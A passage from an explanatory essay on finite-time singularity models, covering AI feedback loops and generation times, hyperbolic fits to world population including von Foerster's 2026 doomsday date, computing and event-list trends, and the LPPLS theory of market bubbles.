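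Solomonoff's model meets the requirement because each generation of chips halves the time needed for the next. Moravec found that much slower progress would also meet it. If the $n$th generation of machines runs $n$ times as fast as the first, the generation times are $1,\frac12,\frac13$ and so on, and progress is just too slow. If it runs $n^2$ times as fast, all the generations together take only 1.64 times as long as the first.

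Stepwise models, then, normally produce acceleration without a singularity. Other work on AI also distinguishes the two. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) distinguishes a finite-time singularity from growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every point in time.

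### Doubling time and generation time

It is easy to mistake a shrinking doubling time for a shrinking generation time. The doubling time during a pass is the length of the pass divided by the number of doublings in it:

$$D_n=\frac{T_n}{\log_2(A_n/A_{n-1})}$$

It can fall because passes become shorter or because each pass achieves more. In the loop that adds $A^2$ once a year, it falls only because each pass achieves more.

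| Pass | Level afterward | Doublings in the pass | Doubling time (months) | Generation time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 12 |
| 3 | 42 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 12 |
| 4 | 1,806 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 10.8 | 1.1 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 21.6 | 0.55 | 12 |

From the third pass on, the doubling time roughly halves each year. This resembles the population in the last section that reached infinity after 69.3 years, but that population's doubling time halved with every doubling. Here it halves only once per pass, and each pass still takes twelve months but contains more doublings than the last. A doubling time that falls toward zero is a sign of superexponential growth, but it does not show whether the loop itself is getting faster.

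### How far the generation time can fall

The best argument against Ord's conclusion is that AI could shorten its own development cycle. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) examined this using figures from early 2025. At that time, training a leading model took about three months, and leading models came out one to two years apart. A laboratory that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in half the time, provided it can spread the work over enough chips. It can therefore use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the cycle.

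Forethought roughly estimates that once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which is used to halve the training time. Progress still accelerates, but about 20 percent more slowly than it would without retraining.

The delay is longer if full automation comes suddenly, while training is still slow. In Forethought's simulation, software reached infinity about 5 months after full automation if improvements took effect instantly, 10 months if the first training run took 30 days, and about 16 months if it took 100 days. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no retraining.

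These results are compatible with Ord's theorem, because training in the simulation can become arbitrarily fast. Ord doubts that this could happen in reality. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and a better training process takes months. AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but a model that kept redesigning its scaffold without changing itself would probably soon run out of improvements. Each loop could get much shorter but still have some minimum length. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion could still happen with such a minimum, but growth could not become infinite in a finite time.

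### From acceleration to an S-curve

With a minimum generation time, growth eventually becomes linear if each pass through the feedback loop adds a fixed amount, or exponential if each pass adds a fixed percentage. Ord finds a fixed percentage gain quite plausible.

For example, suppose that each pass raises capability by 50 percent. The first takes 12 months, and each later pass takes 20 percent less time than the one before. With no minimum pass time, infinitely many passes fit into 60 months, so capability reaches infinity at month 60. If no pass can take less than a month, the loop reaches this floor after 12 passes, around month 56, when capability is about 130 times its starting level. From then on capability grows by 50 percent a month. It is about 660 times its starting level at month 60 and about 85,000 times a year later. The growth rate stops rising at the floor, but it stays twelve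 times as high as it was at the start.

Exponential growth can't continue forever either, because a ceiling on capability eventually turns it into an S-curve. Ord models this by subtracting from $f(A)$ a damping term that starts near zero and grows to equal $f(A)$ at some level of capability. The ceiling could be the limit of intelligence itself, but a lower one could come first, set by the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, a shortage of training data in some fields, or a weakness in the AI that started the process. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

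Burtsev's model shows that the feedback loop can weaken before capability reaches the technology's limit. As research gets harder near that limit, the reproduction number falls toward zero. Once it drops below 1, improvements no longer amplify one another, although capability keeps rising. A new scientific idea could raise the limit and start the process again.

Ord combines the floor and the ceiling into a sequence of four phases, which he numbers from zero:

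- **Phase 0:** Humans do the research, and capability grows exponentially at the human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI does more and more of the work and shortens the generation time. The growth rate climbs, so growth is superexponential.
- **Phase 2:** The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, at a machine pace.
- **Phase 3:** Capability passes an inflection point and levels off below the ceiling.

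A hyperbola could describe phase 1 well but would give wrong predictions if extended into phase 2. The fit would fail even before phase 1 ended, because the growth rate rises more and more slowly as it nears its maximum. The sequence also requires each pass to add a fixed percentage. If the percentage kept rising, growth would remain superexponential even after the generation time stopped falling.

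Feedback loops that stop short of a singularity could still be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade's worth of AI progress each year.

### Measures that can reach infinity

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers, for example, often describe reliability by the mean time between failures. If a system fails on 10 percent of its tasks and improves by one percentage point a month, its success rate rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 percent. Meanwhile, the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 20 after five months, 100 after nine months and infinity after ten. This is a perfect hyperbola, but at the critical time the system merely stops making mistakes.

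Physicists call a singularity that comes only from the choice of coordinates a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, though physicists took decades to establish that it was one. The singularity at the center remains in any coordinates.

METR's AI time horizons behave somewhat like a mean time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean that a model could do the benchmark's kinds of task perfectly at any length. The model might still be unable to learn continually or from few examples, and another model might do harder tasks with less computing power. A longer time horizon also would not necessarily feed back into faster research, because it measures how long a model can work, not how fast.

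Gains in computing efficiency may also be limited in what they can achieve. Much recent AI progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not produce good results on tasks where no such check exists.

By contrast, taking the logarithm of a quantity never removes a singularity, because the logarithm goes to infinity whenever the quantity does. It only changes the type of growth. It turns a double exponential into an ordinary exponential, just as the Elo scale turns exponential progress in chess into a straight line.

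### Two readings of a critical time

A hyperbola can fit current and near-future growth accurately and then stop applying, even if the real quantity cannot reach infinity at the critical time the model predicts. Sandberg quotes economists who called a theory of knowledge plausible only if it never gives infinite knowledge in finite time, and who concluded that knowledge must grow exponentially. He objects that no model has to hold forever.

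On this reading, the critical time is where the equation fails. The equation can support forecasts well before that date, and it implies that something must change before then. It doesn't show what will change or whether the change will be sudden. Ord adds that the useful part of a hyperbola may be brief but still cover an enormous range of capability.

Johansen and Sornette give the predicted date more weight because they hold that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", like the point at which a material changes phase. Their example is Euler's disk, a coin spun on a table. As it settles, it wobbles faster and faster, and in theory it makes infinitely many turns in a finite time. In reality, air drag and friction with the table limit the acceleration and then stop the coin abruptly, close to the predicted time.

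This reading allows a forecast of a real event near the critical time, so it needs more evidence. For the coin, the mechanism is known from physics. For world population, Johansen and Sornette estimated a critical time of about 2052, but the growth rate had already peaked around 1970. They explained that friction and finite size had rounded off the singularity, and that the gap of about 80 years was only 4 percent of the record they studied. If a gap that large is acceptable, few observations could count against the theory.

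The more distant the limit, the better the critical time estimates the date of the change. The growth rate on a hyperbola is inversely proportional to the time remaining, so if the limit allows the rate to rise a hundredfold, the trend can follow the hyperbola until 1 percent of the time remains, and the critical time is a good estimate. If the limit allows the rate only to double, the trend leaves the hyperbola with half the time remaining. Growth can continue after this change rather than halt or crash. In the example with a one-month floor, it left the hyperbola about four months before the critical time and continued as a rapid exponential.

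### What measurements cannot show

The blow-up condition depends on $f(A)$ at every level up to infinity, but data cover only a finite range. Beyond that range, growth could speed up or slow down enough to change the outcome. So measurements can't prove or rule out an approaching singularity unless we assume a particular formula for $f(A)$. Ord counts a positive result on a test like Cunningham and colleagues' as only limited evidence for an explosion, because the strength of the loop may change as AI improves.

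Acceleration takes time to detect, even when its mathematical form is known. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* considers an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and has to decide whether improvements come at a constant rate or at a rate that rises by a known percentage each time. With the paper's illustrative values and improvements of 10 percent each, its formula implies that the observer needs about 29 improvements to keep both kinds of error at 5 percent. By then the software is about 15 times better than at the start. Real observers see only occasional model releases and noisy test scores.

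As the singularity approaches, the random variation in its date shrinks only in proportion to the time left. In the same example, the standard deviation is always about 14 percent of the expected time remaining. The date also depends on what the starting doubling time measures. A doubling time of 4.5 months puts the singularity 16.65 months away if it describes the growth rate at the start, and 19 months away if it describes the first actual doubling, during which growth is already speeding up.

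Fast progress alone does not show whether a feedback loop is self-amplifying. Burtsev notes that a large increase in computing power or staff can produce fast progress without any self-amplification, while a loop that has just become self-amplifying may look like ordinary progress at first. He recommends estimating the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of research over several development cycles. Ord recommends tracking generation times directly and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report how long their main training stages take.

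## Forecasts of a singularity from population, output and computing

Researchers have fitted hyperbolas to long records of population, economic output and technology, and calculated the dates at which the curves become infinite. The best known of these dates, 13 November 2026, has now passed, so we can compare the forecast with the outcome.

### The doomsday equation

The November date comes from von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. In *Doomsday*, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed only to repeat another source.

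Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets denser, because its members compete for food and are easier prey. That assumption gives a logistic curve, which matches fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in laboratory dishes. Von Foerster and colleagues thought people might differ because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might play better, in which case the growth rate would rise with the number of people.

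They let the data decide how strongly it rose. A least-squares fit gave

$$N=\frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. In the growth equation used earlier, this corresponds to a feedback exponent $\delta$ of about 1.01, so each doubling of the population roughly doubled its growth rate. Kremer's model of people and ideas later gave almost the same value, 1, from theory. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7 percent.

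The fraction 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, and Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The exact day was a joke, since the margin of error was 5.5 years either way. In the same spirit, von Foerster and colleagues ran the curve backward and dated "Adam", when the population was one, to about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age astronomers then gave the universe. They also wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

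They took the fit itself more seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They estimated their own margin of error at about ten years. Each margin is roughly 15 to 25 percent of the time then remaining, so the prediction becomes precise only when the date is close.

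They proposed using birth control as part of a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population constant. In 1960 that would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

### The population in November 2026

The World Bank put the world's population at 8.06 billion in mid-2023, the figure Yakovenko uses. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) puts recent growth at about 75 million people a year. At that rate, the population on 13 November 2026 was about 8.3 billion.

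The table compares the 1960 formula with population milestones listed by Johansen and Sornette and with the World Bank figure. The last column gives the critical time of the simplest hyperbola, with an exponent of 1, through each milestone and the one before it. For populations $N_1$ and $N_2$ in years $t_1$ and $t_2$, that date is

$$t_c=\frac{N_2t_2-N_1t_1}{N_2-N_1}$$

If the population had followed a single hyperbola throughout, every row would give the same date.

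| Year | Population (billions) | 1960 formula (billions) | Critical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | |
| 1600 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 3200 |
| 1804 | 1 | 0.85 | 2110 |
| 1927 | 2 | 1.9 | 2050 |
| 1960 | 3 | 2.8 | 2026 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.6 | 2016 |
| 1987 | 5 | 4.7 | 2039 |
| 1999 | 6 | 6.8 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 8.06 | 54 | 2093 |

The predicted critical time moved closer until the 1960s and has moved further away since. An error of one year in a recent milestone would shift the date by several years, much too little to explain the reversal. The milestones for 1927 and 1960 happen to give 2026, almost the same date as the full fit to data ending in 1958. In 1974, the same method would have given 2016.

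World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette. *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics* (2014) dates the end of superexponential growth to the mid-1960s and finds that growth had slowed to about 1 percent a year by the decade before 2014. To stay on the 1960 curve, the population would have had to grow at 29 percent a year in mid-2023.

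The slowdown was gradual, began more than half a century before the critical time, and was visible early only in the growth rate. The real population was above the formula's prediction in 1974 and still above it in 1987, so a chart of the total would have shown no shortfall for nearly two decades after the growth rate peaked.

### The broken link between output and people

The old acceleration depended on the loop in Kremer's model, from people to discoveries to output and back to people. The last link, from output to people, weakened for two reasons. First, human reproduction has a maximum speed, so once output grew faster than any population could, income per person began to rise. Second, in what demographers call the demographic transition, people began to have fewer children than they could afford to feed, because raising a child had become more expensive, education took longer, and many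 couples preferred a small family. This transition had broken the link in Britain by the late nineteenth century, close to Open Philanthropy's date of 1880, and did so for the world as a whole in the 1960s.

Once the link was cut, extra output no longer produced a proportionate number of extra inventors. Machines such as tractors made up for some of the missing farm labor, but they couldn't replace inventors. Rich countries could still move more people into research, but only until everyone suitable was doing it. On this argument, output stopped accelerating because population growth did.

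The timing fits, but other causes could have contributed. If ideas were also getting harder to find, output growth could have stopped accelerating even if the population had grown faster.

AI systems that do research could restore the link, since a growing economy could buy more of them without more births. The critical time would still differ from the old one, because the growth rate and the strength of the feedback would both be different. The feedback might also be much weaker, since $\delta$ was about 1 in the population fit, while estimates for automated software research leave open whether it is positive.

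### Why a hyperbola fits many dates

Johansen and Sornette returned to the question in 2001 with more data. They used United Nations population figures for the years 0 to 1998, the economist J. Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output over the same period, and several stock indices, including a version of the Dow Jones average extended back to 1790. All had grown faster than exponentially.

Finding the critical time was much harder because the records had few points and large fluctuations. The fit was degenerate, meaning that many different curves matched the data almost equally well, with typical errors that differed by only a few percent.

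The fitted date is uncertain because it trades off against the exponent. On a curve of the form $C/(t_c-t)^p$, the growth rate is $p/(t_c-t)$, so a later critical time $t_c$ with a larger exponent $p$ can give nearly the same recent growth rate. When Johansen and Sornette fixed the critical time for population at 2030, 2040 and 2050, the best exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. When they fitted the date as well, they got 2078 and an exponent of 1.9. For 1998, the last year of data, these four curves imply growth rates of 2.8, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.4 percent. The data constrain the ratio of the exponent to the time remaining much better than they constrain either one.

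All four rates were also too high. The population took twelve years to grow from 5 to 6 billion, an average of 1.5 percent a year. The curves had to match two thousand years of acceleration, so they missed the slowdown at the end.

The same simple formula gave a critical time of 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P index of US shares. For world output, Johansen and Sornette did not estimate the critical time from the data, but set it to 2040, 2050 or 2060 and checked that a power law fitted acceptably. For both output and share prices, they applied the power law to the logarithm of the quantity, which makes the quantity itself grow even faster than a hyperbola.

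Their main estimate of 2052, plus or minus ten years, comes from a more elaborate formula that adds oscillations that speed up toward the critical time, an idea from the study of market crashes. The oscillations reduced the typical error for population by a factor of about four, but they required three more adjustable parameters. The best fit gave 2056 and the second best gave 2079.

To test the result, Johansen and Sornette refitted eight versions of the population data, most of them with a few points removed from one end. All but the version that stopped in 1970 gave dates within the ten-year margin. The margin describes how much the date moved when a few points changed, and does not cover the possibility that the formula was wrong.

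An even more flexible formula gave 2053 for the Dow. Johansen and Sornette kept only five of the fits and rejected the rest because their parameters lay outside a range based mainly on earlier crashes. The agreement with the population date is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

The Dow fit also predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. To reach 100,000 in 2026, it would then have had to rise by 150 percent in about two years, and no such rise followed.

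### A hyperbola that began in 1700

Yakovenko reanalyzed population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 with a simpler method. If population follows $N=C/(t_c-t)$, then $1/N=(t_c-t)/C$, so a plot of $1/N$ against time should be a straight line that falls to zero at the critical time $t_c$.

No single line fits the whole record. Until about 3000 BCE, growth was roughly exponential, and the population took 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. Growth then accelerated gently on a curve with a singularity in 3130. Around 1700 the line became about four times as steep, and from then until 2000 it pointed to a singularity in 2030. The milestones in the table show a similar change, since the pair for the years 1 and 1600 gives a critical time of 3200.

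Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and finds that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. If the older trend had continued, the world would have about 0.8 billion people today. Von Foerster's equation used a single hyperbola for two thousand years of population growth, but on this analysis it described only the last three centuries. The critical time moved by 1,100 years when the economy changed, which no fit to the earlier data could have predicted.

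After 2000 the plot bends away from zero. Yakovenko describes the bend by rounding off the hyperbola:

$$N=\frac{C}{\sqrt{(t_c-t)^2+\tau^2}}$$

Far from the critical time, this is almost the same as the original curve. Near it, the constant $\tau$ keeps the denominator above zero, so the population peaks at $t_c$ instead of becoming infinite. The best fit has $\tau=32$ years and a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. Yakovenko suggests that growth could not keep accelerating once it was changing society within a single human lifetime. This resembles Ord's minimum generation time, which also prevents growth from becoming infinite.

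The rounded curve fits the population total well but the growth rate badly. Its growth rate peaks at about 1.6 percent in the late 1990s, but the actual rate peaked at 2.1 percent around 1970. For 2026 the curve gives growth of 0.4 percent, less than half the recent rate. If the population kept growing by 75 million a year after 2023, it passed the predicted maximum of 8.23 billion in late 2025. Yakovenko's project page *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, last updated in February 2026, still presents the peak as close. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the peak in the mid-2080s.

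The date also depends on how the curve is rounded off. The physicist Sergei Kapitza rounded off the speed of growth instead of the population, so that the population levels off without falling. That gave him a critical time of about 2007, which he later moved to 2000. Yakovenko objects that neither date fits the straight part of the plot, which points to 2030. Neither formula includes births, deaths or anything else that determines whether the population will fall.

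### A century of information technology

Researchers can measure computing performance directly instead of inferring it from population. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) examines six measures: storage per unit of volume, data transmission speed, calculations per second, and the amount of each that a dollar buys. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data start with punch cards and the calculation data with mechanical calculators. Each series includes only record-setting machines, so it follows the best technology of its time.

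Nagy and colleagues fitted a family of curves with an adjustable shape. One setting gives exponential growth, and settings on either side give slower or faster growth. All six measures grew faster than exponentially, and the difference was statistically significant. In the fitted curves, the doubling time falls linearly to zero at the critical time. These dates were so uncertain that the researchers considered them useless for timing anything.

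They then tried two curves without a singularity: a double exponential, which Kurzweil had proposed, and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a breakpoint, after which growth is faster. They compared the curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. The differences were too small to show which curve was best, although all the evidence was against a single exponential.

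A century of data was therefore not enough to distinguish a trend heading for a singularity from one that had already passed a breakpoint and returned to steady growth. The economist William Nordhaus had found such a break in computer speeds around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues doubted that two exponentials would forecast well, because a trend that has changed once could change again. That possibility is a good reason to distrust a forecast based on two exponentials, but it does not make a hyperbola more likely.

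US patents have not accelerated in this way. Bellina and colleagues found that their number has grown exponentially since about 1900, with no sign of a singularity. Patents combine existing technologies, which the US patent office labels with codes. The number of patents rose exponentially with the number of codes, but the number of codes grew only linearly until 1980. Combining technologies can therefore produce explosive growth in principle, but the growth remains exponential if new technologies to combine appear slowly enough. A patent count is a poor measure of how good the inventions are, so this result does not contradict the one for computing.

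### Counting the great events of history

Lists of major events cover a much longer period. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes a list of 27 milestones, compiled by Modis, that runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov listed 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. In both lists, the gaps between events get shorter over time.

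Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each gap into a rate, in events per year, and fitted a power law. Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential, but a hyperbola fitted far better. For Modis's list the rate was

$$\frac{2.054}{2029-t}$$

The formula gives about one major event per thousand years two thousand years before the critical time, and about one per century two hundred years before it. Panov's list gave almost the same formula, with a numerator of 1.886 and a critical time of 2027. Each curve accounted for 99.9 percent of the variation in the rates.

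An obvious objection is that the choice of events could create the apparent acceleration. People know recent history in more detail than ancient history, and a list that covers billions of years has room for only a few entries from each era. Suppose that a compiler picks events 16,000, 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago. The gap after each event is half its distance from the present, so the rate of events is 2 divided by that distance. This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in the compiler's own time, and its numerator is nearly the same as in Korotayev's formulas. Choosing events this way would produce the hyperbola even if history had not accelerated.

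Korotayev admits that he at first had "serious doubts" about the lists and many complaints about how events were chosen and dated. He changed his mind because the two lists were independent. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other's project, and they had no source in common. Their events hardly match for long stretches of prehistory.

Two people who compile lists of events independently don't copy each other, but they can still share a habit of including more entries from recent times. Disagreement over which events to include strengthens this objection, because if different events give the same curve, the curve may come from how people spread entries over time.

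Another reply relies on population calculations by Alexey Fomin, which Korotayev cites. They show that world population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between successive events on the human part of Panov's list, while the gaps between events shrank by about the same factor. This could mean that a larger population brings the next revolution sooner, but the match adds little evidence beyond the two fits. Any two hyperbolas of this kind with the same critical time will match in this way, because both rates of change depend only on the time remaining.

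Korotayev reads the date around 2029 as a sign of an inflection point after which development slows down, not of an explosion, because population growth left its hyperbolic curve decades before the critical time. He thinks the slowdown has already begun. Kurzweil saw accelerating progress in the same list, and the fitted curve doesn't show which of them is right.

### How far to trust a fitted date

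The table collects critical times from different analyses of similar records, including new fits by Bellina and colleagues.

| Record | Analysis | Critical time |
|---|---|---|
| Population, years 0–1958 | Von Foerster and colleagues | 2027 |
| Population, years 0–1998 | Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | 2078 |
| Population, years 0–1998 | Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | 2052 |
| Population, from 1700 | Yakovenko | 2030 |
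| Population, 1000–2020 | Bellina and colleagues | 2084 |
| World output, 700–2018 | Bellina and colleagues | 2048 |
| Modis's events | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis's events | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 |
| Panov's events | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov's events | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 |

The singularity dates forecast from population alone span 57 years, far more than their stated margins of error. Bellina and colleagues forecast 2084, plus or minus 0.6 years. They forced their curve to pass through the actual population in 2020 and fitted only how fast it bends. The margin is small because that choice left little else to vary. The fitted curve also predicts growth of about 120 million people in the year after 2020, 60 percent more than the 75 million a year that they report.

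Forecasts from event lists are no more stable. Panov got 2004 from his own list, and two other analyses of it gave 2016 and 2027. Forecasts from Modis's list disagree partly because of how the events were dated. Modis counted years back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues counted the same numbers back from 2020, which moves every event and the singularity 20 years later. Without that shift, their date would be about 2038.

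The last few data points largely determine the critical time, although a record of two thousand or four billion years makes the fit look impressive. Moving the critical time by 20 years changes the predicted growth rate 2,000 years earlier by only 1 percent, much less than the uncertainty about ancient populations. For year 1, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people, a third of the figure that Johansen and Sornette use. They note that all population figures for past centuries come from some kind of statistical model, so a smooth curve through them partly describes the model.

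This helps explain why the singularity usually appears soon after the data end. Bellina and colleagues conclude that a reliable date is almost impossible to estimate, and that the estimate depends strongly on where the data stop. They add that the infinity comes from treating growth as continuous. When they calculated Modis's sequence one event at a time, the next milestones came in 2045 and 2065, so the series continued past its supposed singularity in 2058.

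Yakovenko defends such forecasts by arguing that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny compared with all of human history. The same argument applies to the 1960 forecast if it meant only that the old trend had to end by about 2027. But Bellina and colleagues point out that their equations include no outside limits, so the critical time is practically unrelated to whatever slows the real trend. Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, and the 1960 equation had no variable for that choice.

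## How the theory of market bubbles explains a crash

The best-known mathematical theory of market bubbles, which Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette (2000) set out in *Crashes as Critical Points*, derives a critical time from traders' choices. Traders who imitate one another make a crash more and more likely, and the price has to rise faster and faster to make that risk worth taking.

### Repaying holders for the risk

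Johansen and colleagues consider an asset that pays no dividends. Its fundamental value, the value of the income it will bring its owner, is zero, so its whole price is a bubble. For an ordinary share, the model describes the part of the price above the fundamental value. The researchers ignore interest and assume that traders care only about their average gain or loss. Under these assumptions, traders bid the price to a level from which the expected change is zero.

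Let $h$ be the crash hazard, the probability per unit of time that a crash happens in the next instant if it has not happened yet. A crash destroys a fraction $\kappa$ of the price $p$. Over a short time $dt$, growth at a rate $\mu$ adds $\mu p\,dt$ to the price, while a crash, which has probability $h\,dt$, costs $\kappa p$. The average gain and loss cancel when

$$\mu p\,dt=\kappa p\times h\,dt,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\mu=\kappa h$$

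Suppose a crash would cut the price by 25 percent. If the chance of a crash this month is 4 percent, the price must rise by about 1 percent in a month without a crash. If the chance is 20 percent, the price must rise by about 5 percent.

It may seem that danger should push a price down. In the model it makes the price climb faster, because otherwise nobody would hold the asset. Adding up the growth since a starting date $t_0$ gives

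$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{p(t_0)}=\kappa\int_{t_0}^{t}h(s)\,ds$$

This half of the theory applies only to things that people buy and sell. Nobody holds a trend in chip density or AI capability as an investment, so nobody needs faster growth to compensate for the risk of loss as the trend nears its end.

### How imitation raises the hazard

The equation $\mu=\kappa h$ holds for any crash hazard, so the model needs a separate reason for the hazard to accelerate. Johansen and colleagues place the traders in a network of family, friends and colleagues. Each trader is in one of two states, such as buying ($+1$) or selling ($-1$). At each moment trader $i$ takes the state

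$$s_i=\text{sign}\left(K\sum_j s_j+\sigma\varepsilon_i\right)$$

The sum runs over the trader's neighbors in the network, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random private signal. $K$ is the strength of imitation, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the private signals.

When imitation is weak, traders disagree and their orders roughly cancel. As the strength of imitation, $K$, nears a critical value $K_c$, agreement spreads through ever larger groups of traders, until a slight push can make much of the market sell at once. A crash is therefore a moment of unusual agreement among traders, and it doesn't take important news to set it off. Sornette and Cauwels compare the market at this stage to a ruler standing upright on a fingertip, which any small disturbance can topple.

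On a simple grid of traders, the market's sensitivity to a slight push goes to infinity as $K$ reaches $K_c$. Johansen and colleagues assume that imitation strengthens smoothly and reaches $K_c$ at the critical time $t_c$, and that the crash hazard grows in the same way as the sensitivity:

$$h=b\,(t_c-t)^{-\alpha}$$

We get the same form by applying the basic equation for growth with feedback to the hazard $h$ itself. The equation $dh/dt=ch^{1+\delta}$ gives $\alpha=1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the effective number of other traders who influence a typical trader.

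Before this model appeared, Laloux, Potters and colleagues (1998) objected in *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* that no convincing theory showed crashes to be critical points. The model addresses only part of this objection, because Johansen and colleagues admit that they do not know what drives $K$, and they assume the link between sensitivity and hazard instead of deriving it.

If a few traders have very many connections and most have few, the hazard also oscillates as it rises, and the oscillations speed up toward the critical time. *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* (Ide and Sornette, 2001) derives similar oscillations from two groups of investors. Trend followers buy because the price has risen, and value investors sell when the price is far above their estimate of the fundamental value. Both groups respond more than proportionally to large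 moves, so the price repeatedly overshoots and falls back as it accelerates.

### The LPPLS formula

Putting the oscillating hazard into the price equation gives the formula of the log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model:

$$\ln p=A+(t_c-t)^m\,\big[B+C\cos(\omega\ln(t_c-t)-\phi)\big]$$

It has seven parameters, which researchers estimate from past prices.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
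| $t_c$ | Critical time, when the bubble ends if it has not already crashed |
| $A$ | Logarithm of the price at the critical time |
| $B$ | Size of the climb still to come with one unit of time left, apart from oscillations (negative in a bubble) |
| $m$ | Shape of the acceleration, equal to $1-\alpha$; a smaller value puts more of the rise near the end |
| $C$ | Size of the oscillations |
| $\omega$ | Frequency of the oscillations; a higher value makes successive ones closer in length |
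| $\phi$ | Position within the cycle of oscillation |

Each oscillation is shorter than the one before by a factor of $e^{2\pi/\omega}$. In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen (2001) found that $m$ was between 0.1 and 0.8 and $\omega$ between 6 and 9 before large crashes. At $\omega=9$, each oscillation lasts half as long as the one before. If the last three peaks came 12 months and then 6 months apart, the later gaps would be 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, which add up to 6 months, so the critical time would be 6 months after the latest peak. Oscillations are useful for forecasting because a smooth curve indicates this date much less clearly.

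The formula uses the logarithm of the price, on the assumption that a crash removes a fixed fraction of the price. If a crash instead removes a fraction of the gain made during the bubble, the natural variable is the price itself, according to *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* (1999).

### A finite price and an uncertain crash

In this model, the price stays finite and a bubble can end without a crash, contrary to what loose comparisons between a bubble and a singularity suggest.

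The exponent $m$ has to be between 0 and 1. As with the earlier curve $p=e^{tp}$, the slope then becomes infinite at the critical time, but the price stays finite, reaching $e^A$. If $m$ were 1 or more, the price would not accelerate.

The same condition leaves a chance that no crash happens. The probability of reaching date $t$ without one is $e^{-\int h}$, and the price equation gives the value of that integral. Combining them, we get

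$$P(\text{no crash by }t)=\left(\frac{p(t_0)}{p(t)}\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

The probability depends only on how far the price has risen and how much a crash would lower it. In the table, the price rises from 100 to 200 in two years with $m=0.5$ and no oscillations, and a crash would lower it by 25 percent.

| Months left | Price | Growth per month | Crash hazard per month | Chance of no crash so far |
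|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100 | 1.4% | 6% | 100% |
| 12 | 123 | 2.0% | 8% | 44% |
| 6 | 141 | 2.9% | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 157 | 4.1% | 16% | 17% |
| 1 | 174 | 7.1% | 28% | 11% |
| 0 | 200 | infinite | infinite | 6% |

The bubble reaches its critical time without a crash in about 6 percent of cases. This possibility is essential to the theory, because if traders knew that a crash was certain by a given date, they would try to sell before it, and the bubble could never have formed.

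The critical time is the single most likely moment for a crash because the hazard is greatest then, but it can still be a poor forecast of the date. In this example, the crash has a 75 percent chance of coming more than six months before the critical time.

The formula also does not describe what happens after the critical time. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) stress in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* that the formula models bubbles, not crashes, and that a bubble can end in a smooth change to slower growth.

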